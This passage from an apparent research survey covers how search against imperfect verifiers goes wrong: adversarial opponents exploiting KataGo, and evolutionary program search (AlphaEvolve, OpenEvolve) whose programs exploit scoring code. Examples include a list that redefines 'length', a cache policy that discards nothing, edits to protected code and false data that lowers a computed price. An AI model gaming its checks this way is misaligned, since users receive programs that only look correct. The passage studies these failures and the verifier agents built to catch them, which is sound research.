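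An opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo learned to steer games into a rare kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. The opponent loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by playing better Go. KataGo's estimated win probability typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before a decisive loss.

| KataGo's search per move | Games KataGo lost | Games played |
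|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped here, so this is not overoptimization, but search was a slow way to correct the network. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The network and the opponent stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of search, although the last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The opponent was trained to cause this mistake, so the loss rates don't show how often KataGo makes it in ordinary games.

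KataGo's developers then added similar positions to its training. The original opponent won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000, though the last figure comes from only 40 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. In each case they trained a new opponent against the defended program, which searched 65,536 visits per move:

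| Defence | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own retraining, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different network architecture | 78% |

The nine rounds protected the network well against opponents it had already met, but it still failed on small variations that people find no harder to handle. More search sometimes made up for this. One new opponent won 81 percent of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A verifier retrained on the overrated candidates that a search has found may likewise still overrate similar ones.

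### Evolutionary program search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and code that scores programs. A language model proposes edits, the scoring code runs each new program, and the system keeps high-scoring programs as parents for further edits. The system also uses the score to choose the final program.

Evolutionary search can turn one scoring error into many bad programs because it creates new programs by editing high-scoring ones. Suppose one program in 1,000 gets the top score by exploiting a gap in the scoring code without doing the task. Among 2,000 independently generated programs, about two would do this. Now suppose an evolutionary search finds such a program after 1,000 edits and from then on edits only the top scorer. If 90 percent of edits leave the exploit intact, about 900 of the next 1,000 programs will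 contain it. Both searches would return an exploit, but almost half of the programs from the evolutionary search would contain the same one.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found overoptimization in practice. On a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs in the worst run all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Three of the paper's five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

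AlphaEvolve's users describe similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, describes exploits as a frequent failure. In one case, the system wrote a new kind of list that redefined "length". *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) sought a formula to measure progress in simplifying a geometric object. In early runs, the formulas exploited information about how far the procedure had gone, such as a count of the objects created so far.

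*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that a search system exploited scoring code that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, a check at multiples of 0.1 would accept the function x(x − 0.1) as non-negative everywhere, although it is negative between 0 and 0.1.

However, a stricter score does not always guide a search better. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they touch, the same paper considers a score that counts the touching cylinders and rejects every illegal arrangement. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it could reward near misses. Such a score can steer a search if an exact check makes the final decision.

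Scoring code can also fail to enforce a rule that its author takes for granted. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, another evolutionary program-search system, to find rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory. One evolved program discarded nothing, and the scoring code accepted it because the code never checked how many items were kept. Another program changed code that comments marked as protected. OpenEvolve did not enforce those marks, and its default prompt did not mention them. The paper excludes that result and reports an earlier program whose ancestors had, by chance, left the protected code unchanged.

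In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a second AI agent reviewed the setup for known kinds of exploit before each search began. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that adds a check during the search. A separate agent inspects each program that passes the scoring code, and flagged programs cannot become parents of new programs. This could stop an exploit from spreading, but the agent is also an imperfect verifier, so an exploit that passes both checks can still spread.

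Running a program again does not always expose an exploit. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, one task was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The scoring code calculated each plan's price from connection data that the program submitted, so a program could lower the calculated price by submitting false data. A second run gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error. Removing one such program lowered a search method's relative score from 1.08 to 1.05.

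A search can give disappointing results even when no candidate exploits the verifier, because the highest of many noisy scores can be an overestimate. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and the designs improved less than expected on test data. Reward hacking also occurred in this project, but the optimizer's curse can produce such a gap by itself.

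Most of these reports have no comparison group, so they don't show whether evolutionary search was worth the compute it used. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* compared it with independent sampling for the same amount of generated text, after removing exploits. Evolutionary search was better by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was better by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible. Edits to a good program kept improving it on that problem, while on the other four tasks a fresh program was almost as useful as an edited one.

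### Coding agents that make several attempts

Iyengar's analysis of coding agents compares different selection rules on the same attempts, 22 by one agent at each of 492 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. When a fixed score threshold filtered a single attempt per issue, the resolve rate fell from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, so the filter rejected about 23 percent of the correct repairs. The resolve rate treats a wrong repair the same as no repair, so a filter could still be worthwhile where wrong repairs do more harm than no repair.

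Choosing the highest-scoring attempt avoids this loss because it always returns a repair. With two or more attempts, it did better than every threshold that Iyengar tested. The tests used at most 16 attempts, so they cannot rule out a decline in a much larger search.

The verifier was also less useful for choosing between repairs than its overall results suggested. A successful repair outscored a failed one 79 percent of the time across all issues, but 75 percent of the time within a single issue. Repairs to easier issues tended to get higher scores, which helps to predict success but not to choose between attempts at the same issue. No selection rule can help when every attempt fails, and 26 of the benchmark's 500 issues had not been solved by any of 175 submitted systems.

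Laboratories have disclosed some of the ways they select among parallel attempts. According to Dorner and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 used best-of-n in a "high compute" mode, OpenAI reported majority-vote results, and DeepMind's AlphaCode filtered programs with test cases. These systems are older, and the selection method alone does not show whether more attempts would help. Determining that would require coverage and the final success rate at several numbers of attempts.

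### Formal proofs

In formal mathematics, learned scores can guide the search while a proof checker decides whether to accept each proof. Errors in the scores waste computation and cause the search to miss proofs, but they do not cause wrong proofs to be accepted.

The exact solver for small Go problems in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) also used a value network to guide its search but not to decide the answer. On one problem with a rare capturing pattern, the network confidently favoured the wrong side in some positions, which made the problem hard for the solver. Sharing solved patterns between positions corrected the estimates sooner and made the search about 11 times faster. The network's misjudgements only slowed the solver, whereas KataGo lost games through misjudgements of this general kind.

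*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points. They took far longer than the contest allows. It is unclear whether poor guidance of the search caused the two failures, because the generator may never have proposed the necessary steps. Finding out would require repeating the search with different guidance and the same amount of computation.

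A proof checker also cannot verify that the formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about odd primes greater than 2 but writes "even" by mistake. No even prime is greater than 2, so the theorem is true whatever it claims about them, and the checker will accept a short proof. A system that tries several formal versions of a problem and returns the first one it can prove may favour a faulty version because it is easier to prove. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the corresponding task in AlphaEvolve to mathematicians, who must make sure the scoring code reflects the intended mathematics and then prove the general result themselves.
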